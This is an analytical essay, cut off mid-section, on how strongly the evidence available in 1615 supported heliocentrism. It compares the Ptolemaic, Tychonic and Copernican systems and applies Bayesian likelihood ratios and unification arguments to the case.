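# What a well-calibrated reasoner should have believed about heliocentrism in 1615

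## What was in dispute in 1615?

Heliocentrism is the view that the Earth travels round the Sun. Aristarchus of Samos proposed it in antiquity, and Nicolaus Copernicus, a cathedral canon, worked it out in mathematical detail in a book published in 1543. In 1615 most learned Europeans still believed that the Earth was motionless at the centre of the universe. Galileo Galilei, mathematician and philosopher to the Grand Duke of Tuscany, believed that the Earth moved, and the Roman Inquisition had begun investigating a complaint against him.

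Galileo was right about heliocentrism, but that does not settle how strongly the evidence available in 1615 supported it. People often reach true conclusions on poor grounds, as when a juror convicts a guilty man because of his accent. They can also reason well and still doubt something true. A doctor who gives a rare disease a one in ten chance has not made a mistake merely because the patient turns out to have it.

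The physicist Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, traces much of the early resistance to heliocentrism to astronomers and natural philosophers, for whom a moving Earth reopened a whole class of physical problems that had seemed solved. The familiar story instead sets a plainly correct theory against Greek philosophy and Church dogma. The philosopher Finocchiaro, in *Trials and Tribulations of the Modern View of the Universe*, argues that Copernicus gave a reason to think the Earth moves by showing that the known motions of the heavens would follow if it did. That reason would have been decisive only if there were none on the other side, and there were plenty. Finocchiaro judges that the telescope had greatly strengthened the case by 1615 without settling it.

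### Three ways to make a planet go backward

From the ground, the stars appear to circle the sky once a day, keeping the same positions relative to one another. The Sun, the Moon and the five planets visible to the naked eye (Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn) share this daily motion but also drift eastward against the stars. Every so often a planet slows, stops, drifts westward for weeks or months, then stops again and resumes its eastward course. Astronomers call this westward drift retrograde motion, and any theory of the planets has to account for it.

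A model of the planets must also make them run backward at the right times. Timberlake (2013) lists the regularities in *Modeling the History of Astronomy*, a set of classroom simulations of the old systems. Mercury and Venus never stray more than 28 and 48 degrees from the Sun, respectively, and they run backward around the time they line up with it. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn can be at any angle from the Sun, but they run backward only around opposition, when they are on the opposite side of the sky from it. All five look brighter while running backward, Mars most of all.

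The oldest solution still in use in 1615 came from Claudius Ptolemy, who wrote in Alexandria in the second century. In the Ptolemaic system, the Earth is at rest and everything else circles it. Each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves in the same direction around a larger circle, the deferent, which encloses the Earth. On the outer part of the epicycle, the two motions add up and the planet moves quickly eastward. On the inner part, they oppose each other, and the planet moves backward when it is nearest the Earth because its motion on the epicycle is faster. It also looks brightest then because it is so close. To get the timing right, the astronomer must also link each planet's motion to the Sun's. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle must stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the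 epicycle to the planet must stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun.

Copernicus put the Sun near the middle. In his system the Earth spins on its axis once a day, which accounts for the daily turning of the sky, and circles the Sun once a year between the paths of Venus and Mars. The planets only appear to move backward. The Earth moves faster than Mars, on a smaller circle, and overtakes it about every 26 months. As it does, the line of sight from Earth to Mars swings westward against the stars, so Mars seems to drift backward, much as a slower car seems to slide back against distant hills when a faster one passes it. The Earth can overtake Mars only when it is between Mars and the Sun, so the system needs no extra rule to explain why the backward drift happens at opposition, when Mars is closest. Venus and Mercury move faster than the Earth and appear to go backward when they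 overtake it. In *On the Revolutions*, Copernicus describes the planets as borrowing their backward motion from the Earth.

The Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe, whose observatory on the island of Hven made the most accurate measurements before the telescope, published his own system in 1588. In the Tychonic system the Earth rests at the centre, the Moon and the Sun circle the Earth, and the five planets circle the Sun, which carries them with it on its yearly round. This explains why Mars moves backward across the sky at opposition, when it is opposite the Sun as seen from Earth. The Sun's motion carries Mars's whole circle in one direction, while Mars, on the Earth's side of that circle, moves along it in the other direction at about four-fifths of the Sun's speed. Because the Sun's motion is faster, an observer on Earth sees Mars go backward.

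Tycho's diagram confused some of its first readers. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *The Tychonic world system*, one correspondent, Georg Rollenhagen, thought that Mars and the Sun might collide, since their paths cross on the page. They cannot, because Mars circles the Sun and keeps its distance from it wherever the Sun goes. Tycho recommended a working model to show this, and another doubter, Caspar Peucer, received one in brass and found that it helped. But the crossing paths ruled out the solid nested spheres that many astronomers thought carried the planets, so Tycho needed fluid heavens instead. In his caption to the diagram, Tycho promises to remove both the redundancy of Ptolemy and the "Copernican physical absurdity on the motion of the Earth".

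### Copernicus's system with the Earth at rest

Johannes Kepler, the German astronomer who worked with Tycho and inherited his observations, explained the relation between the Tychonic and Copernican systems by comparing them to two ways of drawing a circle with a compass, and *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) repeats the comparison. A draughtsman can turn the pen arm over a still sheet of paper or hold the compass still and turn the paper under it, and the circle on the paper is the same either way.

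A little algebra makes this exact. At a given moment, let $\mathbf{e}$ be the arrow from the Sun to the Earth and $\mathbf{p}$ the arrow from the Sun to some planet. In the Copernican system the Sun stays put, and the arrow from the Earth to the planet is

$$\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{e}.$$

In the Tychonic system the Earth stays put. The Sun lies at $-\mathbf{e}$ from the Earth and the planet lies a further $\mathbf{p}$ from the Sun, so the arrow from the Earth to the planet is

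$$-\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{p},$$

which is the same arrow, with the same direction and the same length. This holds for every planet at every moment. The Sun lies at $-\mathbf{e}$ from the Earth in both systems, and the Moon circles the Earth in both. No observation of the position of the Sun, the Moon or a planet, however precise, could favour Copernicus over Tycho or Tycho over Copernicus.

Ptolemy's system, in simplified form, gets the same directions from the same two arrows. For Mars, the deferent represents $\mathbf{p}$ and the epicycle represents $-\mathbf{e}$; for Venus, the reverse is true. The lengths can differ, because multiplying both of a planet's circles by the same number does not change its direction from the Earth. A Ptolemaic astronomer could therefore choose the scale separately for each planet. Copernicus gives 45 degrees as a round figure for the greatest angle between Venus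 and the Sun, and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71. In the Ptolemaic system, this is the radius of Venus's epicycle divided by the radius of its deferent, which does not determine Venus's distance. For a follower of Copernicus or Tycho, it is the radius of Venus's orbit divided by the distance between the Earth and the Sun. As Timberlake remarks, geometry permits a choice of scales that makes all three systems match, though Ptolemy would never have made that choice.

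An observation that depended on a planet's distance from Earth, and not only its direction, could therefore count against Ptolemy's own arrangement. Galileo made such an observation in late 1610, when he saw the phases of Venus through his telescope, but the phases could not distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's.

The simplified versions use plain circles and steady speeds, while the full systems had off-centre circles and further devices to reproduce the planets' uneven motion. The equivalence is also only geometric, and printed tables could differ because each astronomer fitted his own numbers. Astronomers could still take better numbers from one system and use them in the other, and some did. David Origanus, a professor of mathematics at Frankfurt on the Oder, believed that the Sun goes round the Earth. OU Libraries, which hold a copy of his planetary tables of 1609, note that the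 first edition relied on tables derived from Copernicus and that the revised one took its figures for the Sun and Moon from Tycho.

The systems of Copernicus and Tycho still differed over the stars and physics. Tycho centred the stars on the Earth. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody had seen this shift, and Copernicus replied that the stars are too far away for it to be visible. The universities taught Aristotle's physics, in which heavy matter comes to rest at the centre of the universe and only the heavens circle for ever. A yearly motion of the Earth was incompatible with this physics. Tycho described the Earth as "that hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion" (quoted in Graney, 2011, *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*).

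The title of Galileo's 1632 *Dialogue* names only the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus. A reader who assumes these were the only two options will think the case for Copernicus was much stronger than it was, because nearly all the evidence against Ptolemy's system did not count against Tycho's.

### Four claims under one name

It is natural to speak of people in 1615 as being for or against Copernicus. But his theory joined several claims, and a person could believe some of them and reject the rest:

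- the planets circle the Sun;
- the Earth spins on its axis once a day;
- the Earth circles the Sun once a year;
- Copernicus's own arrangement of circles is exact.

Copernicus himself separated the claims that the Sun is in the middle of the planets' spheres, that the Earth spins daily, and that it travels around the Sun yearly. Each has its own postulate among the seven in the *Commentariolus*, a short manuscript essay he sent to a few friends about thirty years before he published *De revolutionibus*. In that book, too, he argues first for the spin and then calls the Earth's position another question, no less important.

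Copernicus begins his argument about the planets with an idea from Martianus Capella, a late Roman encyclopedist, that Mercury and Venus circle the Sun. He extends it to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn because these planets are always nearest to the Earth when they are opposite the Sun in the sky, and farthest when they appear close to it. A follower of Tycho could agree with him up to this point. Copernicus then places the Earth and its Moon in the gap between Venus and Mars and sets them moving, but evidence that the other planets circle the Sun is not necessarily evidence that the Earth does.

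His opponents made the same distinctions. Francesco Ingoli, a priest who sent Galileo an essay against the Copernican system in January 1616, raised different objections to different motions. In the Latin text in *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012), he grants that one Copernican reply would work for the daily spin but denies that it works for the yearly motion. He also cites Tycho's argument that the Earth's yearly motion should affect the apparent path of a comet opposite the Sun. Tycho had found no such effect. Ingoli objects separately to what Copernicus called the Earth's third motion, a slow turning of the axis that Copernicus added to keep it pointing the same way through the year. He observes that rejecting the yearly motion means rejecting this third motion too.

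Some astronomers accepted that the Earth spins but not that it orbits the Sun. Copernicus found the idea in reports of the ancient Greeks Heraclides and Ecphantus, who had the Earth rotate in the middle of the universe. Nicolaus Reimers, known as Ursus, published a system in 1588 in which the planets circle the Sun, the Sun circles the Earth, and the Earth spins in place. Origanus adopted a similar system and attributed the spin to magnetism. *Galileo in early modern Denmark, 1600-1650* (2014) reports that Christian Longomontanus, one of Tycho's most trusted assistants, also added the Earth's spin to Tycho's system. This was a reasonable position. If the Earth spins, the whole heaven does not have to circle it once a day, and spinning in place creates no stellar parallax. The objections from falling bodies still apply, however.

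The claim about exact circles was the weakest. Copernicus wanted every heavenly motion to be a combination of steady circular motions, which required him to add small epicycles of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004) points out that the Sun is not exactly at the centre of his system. In the *Commentariolus*, the centre of the Earth's circle is one twenty-fifth of the circle's radius away from the Sun. Kepler, one of the ablest defenders of the moving Earth, had already given up Copernicus's circles by 1609, when he published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse.

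| Position | Planets circle the Sun | Earth spins daily | Earth circles the Sun yearly | Copernicus's circles are exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | no | no | no | no |
| Tycho | yes | no | no | no |
| Ursus, Origanus | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kepler from 1609 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Copernicus | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The whole package of claims can be no more probable than its least probable part. A reasoner could rightly give almost no weight to Copernicus's exact circles and still take the Earth's yearly motion very seriously. It was also possible to be nearly certain that the other planets circle the Sun while doubting that the Earth does. The Inquisition's quarrel with Galileo was over the Earth's motion, so the heliocentrism that matters for judging him is the claim that the Earth travels round the Sun once a year. That claim requires neither exact circles nor any particular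 account of why the Earth moves.

An astronomer could calculate with Copernicus's system without believing it. In the unsigned foreword to Copernicus's book, the Lutheran clergyman Andreas Osiander wrote that astronomical hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" so long as the calculations fit the observations. According to Singham, most astronomers used Copernicus's tables and methods but doubted that the Earth moves. The number of people who used the book is therefore a poor guide to how many believed it.

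### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow means that rain seems as likely as not. A prior is the credence a person has before taking a piece of evidence into account.

What the evidence should do to the prior depends on how well each rival hypothesis predicts it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the new odds between two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ after evidence $E$:

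$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a dealer offers a letter signed in a dead statesman's name. Going by similar letters, a buyer gives a 20% chance that the statesman signed it, 30% that a secretary signed for him, and 50% that someone forged it later. A laboratory then finds that the ink is the right age. The ink would certainly be the right age if the statesman or his secretary signed, but a forger would manage this, say, one time in ten.

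The likelihood ratio between the statesman and a forger is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so the odds of statesman to forger rise from 2 to 5 to 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio between the statesman and the secretary is 1, so those odds stay at 2 to 3. The odds for statesman, secretary and forger are now 20 to 30 to 5, or about 36%, 55% and 9%. The test has nearly doubled the probability that the statesman signed and cut the probability of a forger from 50% to 9%, but the secretary is still the most likely signer.

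Planetary positions have a likelihood ratio of 1 between Copernicus's system and Tycho's, so observing more of them would not change the odds between the two. Saying that an observation "supports heliocentrism" is therefore incomplete without naming the rival it counts against.

The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together, but each ratio must take account of the evidence already counted. Ten experts who all learned their opinion from the same textbook do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. The numbers that go into the rule are also often matters of judgement. For example, the probability that nobody would have seen the stars shift by 1615, if the Earth moves, depends on how far away one could reasonably have thought the stars were. Careful people will differ over such figures, so an honest reasoner will probably end up with a range of credences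 rather than a single number.

A person is well calibrated if their credences match how often their claims turn out to be true, so that about 30% of the claims they hold at 30% are true. A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration. The truth of heliocentrism doesn't show that a scholar who gave it 30% in 1615 was poorly calibrated, since about three in ten such claims should be true. It is stronger evidence against a scholar who gave it one chance in a thousand, but not proof, because even for a well-calibrated person about one in a thousand such claims turns out to be true.

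Calibration alone is also fairly easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. The reasoner in this report is therefore one who is calibrated and also uses all the evidence available in 1615.

### What counts as evidence

This report counts only evidence that was in print or in circulation by the end of 1615. Circulated work counts because much of the argument took place in handwritten letters, including Galileo's on Scripture and astronomy.

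The rule excludes much of what a modern reader has in mind. Isaac Newton's physics, which explained how the Earth could circle the Sun, came in 1687, and the first measurement of a star's parallax in 1838. It also excludes Longomontanus's version of the Tychonic system with a spinning Earth, which appeared in his *Astronomia Danica*. *Further Argument Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010) dates that book to 1622. Ursus and Origanus are early enough to count. Ingoli's essay came a few weeks too late, but the arguments he took from Tycho's letters were already in print, so they count. Galileo had spent years before 1609 on a new science of motion which, as Finocchiaro explains, weakened the physical objections to a moving Earth. He published his main account of it only in 1638, so in 1615 it could inform his own credence but hardly anyone else's.

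The main events run as follows, the last three of them after the cut-off:

- 1543: Copernicus publishes *On the Revolutions* in Nuremberg.
- 1588: Tycho publishes his system; Ursus publishes one with a spinning Earth.
- 1609: Kepler publishes the elliptical orbit of Mars; Galileo turns a telescope on the sky.
- March 1610: Galileo announces mountains on the Moon and four moons of Jupiter.
- Late 1610: Galileo observes the phases of Venus.
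- 1611: Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirm his main observations.
- 1613: Galileo publishes his letters on sunspots and, in December, writes to his former student Benedetto Castelli about Scripture and the Earth's motion.
- 1614: the German astronomer Simon Marius argues that the apparent size of stars in the telescope tells against Copernicus.
- February 1615: a Dominican friar files a complaint against Galileo with the Inquisition.
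- April 1615: Cardinal Robert Bellarmine advises Galileo and the friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini to treat the Earth's motion as a hypothesis only.
- December 1615: Galileo goes to Rome to defend his position.
- January 1616: Ingoli sends Galileo his essay against the Copernican system.
- February 1616: the Inquisition's consultants censure the Earth's motion, and Bellarmine warns Galileo not to hold or defend it.
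- March 1616: the Congregation of the Index, which censored books for the Church, suspends *On the Revolutions* until corrected and bans Foscarini's book outright.

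## Did Copernicus's system fit or explain the planets better than its rivals?

For almost forty years Tycho Brahe checked the predictions of Copernicus and Ptolemy against the sky. To predict a planet's position from either theory, astronomers first computed general tables, then used these to work out an ephemeris, a list of positions for each day of a particular year. Most astronomers knew Ptolemy's predictions through the Alfonsine tables, which a team in Toledo computed for King Alfonso X in the thirteenth century. The German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold computed the Prutenic tables from Copernicus's book and published them in 1551.

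An essay in the review Inference collects the cases from 1564 to 1601 in which Tycho's notebooks record an observation beside predictions based on both Copernicus and Ptolemy. Tycho made the first of these observations on 1 May 1564, when he was seventeen. The Copernican ephemeris was closer for Mars and Jupiter, and the Ptolemaic one was closer for Venus and Saturn. Neither was accurate, and the Copernican position for Venus was off by three degrees, about six times the width of the full Moon.

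The table below shows how often each was closer. Longitude is a planet's position along the zodiac, and latitude is its distance north or south of the Sun's yearly path.

| Body | Longitude: Copernicus closer | Longitude: Ptolemy closer | Latitude: Copernicus closer | Latitude: Ptolemy closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 20 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Venus | 11 | 19 | 6 | 20 |
| Moon | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
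| Sun | 15 | 54 | – | – |
| Mars | 51 | 7 | 17 | 38 |
| Jupiter | 35 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Saturn | 30 | 16 | 17 | 22 |

For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn together, Copernicus was closer in longitude in 116 of 148 comparisons. Ptolemy was closer for the Sun in 54 of 73, and for the latitudes of the three outer planets in 84 of 132. Across all longitude and latitude comparisons, Copernicus was closer in 248 and Ptolemy in 240, with 11 ties. These counts don't reflect the size of the margins, which sometimes differed greatly. For Saturn's longitude, the median margin was two degrees when Copernicus was closer and three minutes (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree) when Ptolemy was.

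Historians have usually seen little difference in accuracy between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's. Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1962 that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Owen Gingerich wrote in 1973 that it was relatively hard to tell the two sets of tables apart before Tycho's systematic observations. Inference presents the notebooks as a refutation of this view, and contrasts Kuhn's remark with his 1957 statement that the Prutenic tables were measurably better for most purposes. But Kuhn also wrote in 1957 that Copernicus's mathematics was intrinsically no more accurate. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a set of tables and the other is about a theory. The notebooks don't refute Gingerich's remark either, because it concerns the period before Tycho's observations, and only 16 of the 301 comparisons in longitude date from before 1580.

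### Better tables and a moving Earth

Tycho made many of his comparisons close together. Of the 59 for Mars, 16 come from 1591; of the 73 for the Sun, 33 come from 1583. A table's error for a planet is nearly the same from one day to the next, so a run of fifteen comparisons is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen. Ptolemy was closer for Venus in all nine comparisons of April 1589, and Copernicus in all eight of autumn 1591. For Saturn, Ptolemy was closer in all fifteen comparisons of 1600, by five minutes or less, but in only one of the 31 before that.

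A simple way to correct for clustering is to count each planet once per year, for the system that won most of that year's comparisons. Copernicus then leads on the longitudes of the outer planets by 35 to 8 with one tie, about the same proportion as before. Clustering therefore does not account for his lead.

Newer figures probably account for much of it. The Alfonsine tables used a set speed for each planet, and the effect of a small error in speed grows with time. An error of half a minute a year comes to almost three degrees after 340 years, but to only 20 minutes after 40. This drift cannot explain all of the error, because the Ptolemaic error for Saturn grew from under a degree in 1568 to almost three degrees in 1591, then shrank to about 40 minutes in 1600. A rise and fall over a span not much longer than Saturn's 29-year circuit suggests that the figures for the shape or direction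 of its path were also wrong. An astronomer could correct both kinds of error without assuming that the Earth moves.

The Sun is the clearest example of this. The line from the Earth to the Sun is the same in all the systems, yet in March 1585 the Ptolemaic prediction of the Sun's position was about 15 arcminutes too far along the zodiac and the Copernican one about 30 arcminutes too far back. The Moon also circles the Earth in every system, so the Prutenic tables' better timing of lunar eclipses is no evidence that the Earth moves. Even calculations from the same theory could differ widely. For the eclipse of 7 November 1584, the Prutenic tables were wrong by two minutes, while a later edition of them by Michael Maestlin, another German astronomer, was wrong by more than an hour and a half.

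Astronomers had a good reason to use Copernicus's tables for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. *Inference* goes further and concludes that they had a good and purely observational reason to adopt his theory. But a follower of Tycho could use the same numbers, and Tycho himself, who had made the comparisons, kept the Earth at rest.

Few other people could have weighed his results in 1615, because the notebooks were not published until the early twentieth century. Astronomers had to rely on rough experience instead. In 1569 Cyprian von Leowitz, a Bohemian astronomer, told Tycho that Copernicus did better on the outer planets and solar eclipses, and Ptolemy on the inner planets and lunar eclipses. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, a forum essay, argues that better fit was not a main reason for those who accepted the new system.

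### Fitting facts and linking them

Copernicus's admirers also favored his system because they thought it explained facts that Ptolemy's could only reproduce. The difference appears when each system is reduced to a bare scheme that leaves the sizes and speeds of its circles unspecified. In the bare Copernican scheme, the planets, including the Earth, circle the Sun, and those farther out take longer. In the bare Ptolemaic scheme, each planet goes around the Earth on some combination of circles.

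The Copernican scheme makes Mars run backward at opposition and keeps Mercury and Venus near the Sun without any extra rules. Without extra rules, the Ptolemaic scheme would allow Mars to run backward anywhere in the sky, and several times on each circuit, and Mercury and Venus could stray any distance from the Sun. Ptolemy prevented this with rules that tie the epicycles to the Sun.

The backward arcs also get shorter from Mars to Jupiter to Saturn. In Copernicus's system, the arcs reflect the Earth's yearly circle, which looks smaller from farther away, so Saturn, the slowest and most distant planet, should have the shortest arc. A Ptolemaic astronomer sets the relative size of each epicycle separately and could just as easily have given Saturn the longest arc.

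Christopher Clavius, a leading Jesuit astronomer, was unconvinced by such arguments. He wrote in 1581 that Copernicus already knew the apparent motions from the old system of circles, so it was no surprise that such an ingenious man had found another way to reproduce them. Reproducing them did not prove his system true, because true conclusions can follow from false premises. Kepler rejected this reasoning in 1596, writing that with the Sun at the centre an astronomer could "infer one phenomenon from another".

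Clavius was right that a clever enough astronomer can make almost any system fit facts he already knows. Philosophers call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction, in which a theory implies a fact that nobody used to adjust it. Statisticians use the same contrast when they fit a curve to half of their data and test it on the other half. Kepler claimed that the bare Copernican scheme passes this kind of test, even though astronomers had known all the data for centuries.

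### Were the early Copernicans merely lucky?

Many historians and philosophers deny that this gave anyone a good reason to believe Copernicus. They think the early Copernicans had epistemic luck, because their belief was true but their evidence did not justify it. *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi 2023) summarises their argument: every major phenomenon known around 1600 followed from either kind of system once its defenders had added suitable assumptions, so the evidence could not favour either one, and appeals to simplicity were too weak to break the tie, since Copernicus also used many small circles.

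The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued the opposite in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?* (1975). Lakatos judged theories by whether they predicted new facts and whether observers then found some of them. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination* points out that Copernicus's system had no spectacular confirmation before the telescopic observations of Venus in 1610, so by Lakatos's standard nobody had a rational ground for adopting it before then.

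Zahar had already proposed in 1973 that a long-known fact can count as new for a theory if the theory's author did not use it in building the theory. He and Lakatos argued that, by this standard, the planets' backward motions and the fact that Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun immediately supported Copernicus's scheme.

Neil Thomason replied in 1992 that Lakatos and Zahar had applied the standard to an imaginary history, because Copernicus had set out to explain backward motion, the central problem of planetary astronomy. On Zahar's own terms, then, he had accommodated it. Thomason made an exception for the order of the arcs, which did not seem obviously relevant to the layout of the universe. He also objected that they had compared Copernicus with Eudoxus, a Greek astronomer of the fourth century BC, instead of Ptolemy, and had ignored Tycho.

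Crupi's revival of the argument drops the question of what Copernicus had in mind. A fact F strongly supports a theory T, on this account, if three conditions hold:

- (a) F follows from T together with some other observed fact E;
- (b) F does not follow from T alone;
- (c) E and F are logically independent.

Venus is never opposite the Sun in the sky, and it lines up with the Sun at intervals of less than a year. On the Copernican scheme, the first fact follows from the second. A planet outside the Earth's orbit lines up with the Sun at intervals of more than a year, because the Sun must go right round the sky and then catch up with the planet, which has moved in the meantime. Venus must therefore be inside the Earth's orbit, and a planet there can never be opposite the Sun. The scheme alone does not imply the first fact, because it leaves open where Venus is. The two facts are also independent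 of each other. The Moon, for example, lines up with the Sun every month but is also opposite it every month.

In the bare Ptolemaic scheme, Venus could behave like the Moon, so condition (a) fails. Ptolemy's full system includes the rule about Venus's epicycle, so F follows from the system without E, and condition (b) fails. Crupi gets the same result for eight more facts and concludes that the early Copernicans had real evidence for their system.

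The nine facts are weaker evidence than nine independent facts would be, though. For example, one is that Mercury runs backward more often than Venus, and another is that Mercury lines up with the Sun more often than Venus. Both planets run backward around one of their two kinds of alignment with the Sun, so the two facts are nearly a single measurement.

There is also a gap in the first of the nine, that all five planets run backward at times. Let the Earth and an outer planet move on circles of radius $r_E$ and $r$, at speeds $v_E$ and $v$. At opposition, the line of sight from the Earth to the planet turns at the rate

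$$\frac{v-v_E}{r-r_E}.$$

A planet farther from the Sun than the Earth appears to go backward only if its actual speed is lower than the Earth's, and a longer period does not ensure that. A planet one and a half times as far out as the Earth, with a period of 1.3 years, would travel faster than the Earth and never appear to go backward. The Copernican scheme determines where backward motion happens if it happens at all. It guarantees backward motion for all the planets only with the stronger rule that speed falls with distance from the Sun, which Copernicus's planets do obey.

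### How much is the link worth?

Crupi's test gives a yes or a no, but a reasoner with credences needs a likelihood ratio. Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) showed how to get one. On his account, a theory unifies two facts when, assuming the theory is true, learning one provides information about the other.

Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the zodiac and begins moving backward every 2.14 years on average. The first number determines the second in the Copernican scheme, whereas the bare Ptolemaic scheme would allow the second to have any value. If both planets circle the Sun, then in a year the Earth completes one circuit and Mars completes 1/1.88 of one, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a circuit and needs 1/0.468, or 2.14, years to overtake Mars again.

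Suppose an astronomer knows that Mars sometimes appears to move backward but has not yet measured either number. For simplicity, assume each number has 20 equally probable values. The chance of the observed pair is then as follows.

| Scheme | Chance of the period | Chance of the interval, given the period | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 1/20 | 1 | 1/20 |
| Ptolemy, epicycles free | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/400 |
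| Ptolemy, epicycles in step with the Sun | 1/20 | 1 | 1/20 |

Neither number favours Copernicus when taken alone, but the pair favours him over the free version of Ptolemy by 20 to 1. Myrvold measures the support that a fact $e$ gives a hypothesis $h$ by $I(h,e)=\log_2\big(P(h\mid e)/P(h)\big)$, and proves that for two facts

$$I(h,\,e_1\&e_2)=I(h,e_1)+I(h,e_2)+U.$$

The last term, $U$, measures how much $h$ increases the information each fact provides about the other. In the example, $U$ is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, higher for Copernicus than for the free version of Ptolemy. This bonus follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't require assuming that nature prefers simple arrangements.

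The table shows that Ptolemy's system does as well as Copernicus's if its epicycles keep in step with the Sun, and a defender of Ptolemy will say that they always did. Myrvold answers that this version is only one of the many arrangements that the bare Ptolemaic scheme permits, so it gets only a share of that scheme's prior probability. If the share is a tenth, the probability of the observed pair on the whole scheme is 0.1 × 1/20 + 0.9 × 1/400, or 0.00725. Copernicus's advantage then falls from a factor of 20 to about 7.

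Adding a second planet raises the advantage to about 9.8, if the epicycles are either all in step with the Sun or all free. The advantage can never pass 10, however many planets are added, because the version of Ptolemy's system with epicycles in step with the Sun predicts each planet as well as Copernicus's does. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how surprising the connection with the Sun should have seemed to a believer in Ptolemy's system. Some believers did find it strange. Georg Peurbach, a fifteenth-century astronomer who was not a heliocentrist, called the Sun "the common mirror and measure" of the planets' motions.

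A factor of 10 is substantial, but it need not lead to belief. Someone who thought physics made a moving Earth a hundred times less probable than a resting one would still favour the resting Earth by 10 to 1. Myrvold allows for this, but thinks such a person should admit that the connection with the Sun counts in Copernicus's favour.

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that unification in this sense is both too easy and too hard to achieve. The claim that two facts either both hold or both fail lets us infer either one from the other, so it counts as unifying them, yet it explains neither. And a theory that guarantees both facts gets no bonus, even if it traces them to a single cause, because once the theory is given, learning one fact adds nothing about the other.

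Lange's objection matters for defining unification, but it matters less for judging Copernicus, because the factor of 10 comes from the probabilities of the evidence and stays the same whatever we call it. It is still an open question whether tracing many facts to one cause supports a theory beyond what those probabilities already show. Myrvold (2016) concludes in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* that it has at best a limited heuristic role in confirming theories. Thomas Blanchard is more favorable to explanation as a guide to truth, but points out in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* that no reasonable defender of that approach thinks unifying explanations are always more plausible.

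### Does the argument separate Copernicus from Tycho?

The comparison so far has been with Ptolemy, but in Tycho's system the planets circle the Sun too. The two main defenders of the unification argument disagree about how to classify it. Myrvold groups it with Copernicus's system because both centre the planets' orbits near the Sun. Crupi groups it with Ptolemy's, and describes it as "no more than a variant" of the full Ptolemaic system in the version of the paper that Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in *Proofs and Research Programmes*.

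The case for this grouping is mainly geometric. With suitable sizes for the circles, each planet follows the same path around the Earth in Tycho's system as in Ptolemy's, and the only real change is that the Sun is now at the centre of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus. That change made no difference to any observation before 1610. Crupi also cites a 1614 letter in which Galileo wrote that Tycho's view retained "those utmost difficulties which lead one to depart from Ptolemy".

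But the argument from identical paths would also make Copernicus's system a variant of Ptolemy's, since Copernicus's planets follow the same paths relative to the Earth as Tycho's. The test depends on what each bare scheme leaves open, and Tycho's leaves open much less than Ptolemy's. In Tycho's scheme the planets circle the Sun, and without that nothing of his own would be left. Where the backward runs happen, how far apart they are and how their sizes compare all follow from the Sun's motion as easily as from the Earth's. In the Mars example, Tycho's scheme gives the same 1/20 as Copernicus's.

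Galileo does not name the difficulties in the quoted remark, so his letter does not settle the matter either. One difficulty that Tycho's system certainly shared with Ptolemy's was that the whole heaven had to turn around the Earth every day, which is unrelated to unifying the planets' motions.

Copernicus's system may keep a small advantage in explaining why all five planets sometimes appear to run backward. Suppose that planets farther from the Sun move more slowly. If the Earth is a planet, the rule applies to it too, so Mercury and Venus must move faster than the Earth, and Mars, Jupiter and Saturn must move more slowly. All five must then appear to run backward at times. In Tycho's system the rule applies only to the five planets and doesn't determine how fast the Sun goes round the Earth. The Sun's speed could be above all five planets' speeds, below them all, or in any of the four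 gaps between them. All five planets appear to run backward only if the Sun's speed is between those of Venus and Mars, as it is.

If the six places were equally probable, this would favour Copernicus by 6 to 1. That ratio is best treated as an upper limit, because a follower of Tycho might have expected the Sun to fit in with the planets in this way, since its circle is between those of Venus and Mars in size. Kepler's exact law relating the planets' periods to their distances, which holds for the Earth as well as the other planets, would have strengthened the argument, but he did not publish it until 1619.

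The unification argument therefore gave a reader in 1615 good reason to think that the planets circle the Sun, but only slight reason to think that the Earth does. This limits Crupi's reply to the charge of epistemic luck. The early Copernicans had real evidence against Ptolemy, but it gave them little reason to prefer Copernicus to Tycho.

### Why did the same facts not persuade the Greeks?

Crupi raises a further difficulty for the argument. Greek astronomers already knew facts like the nine, and Aristarchus proposed heliocentrism in the third century BC. If those facts made heliocentrism the better theory, and astronomers generally accept the better theory, the Greeks should have accepted it, but the traditional view is that hardly any did.

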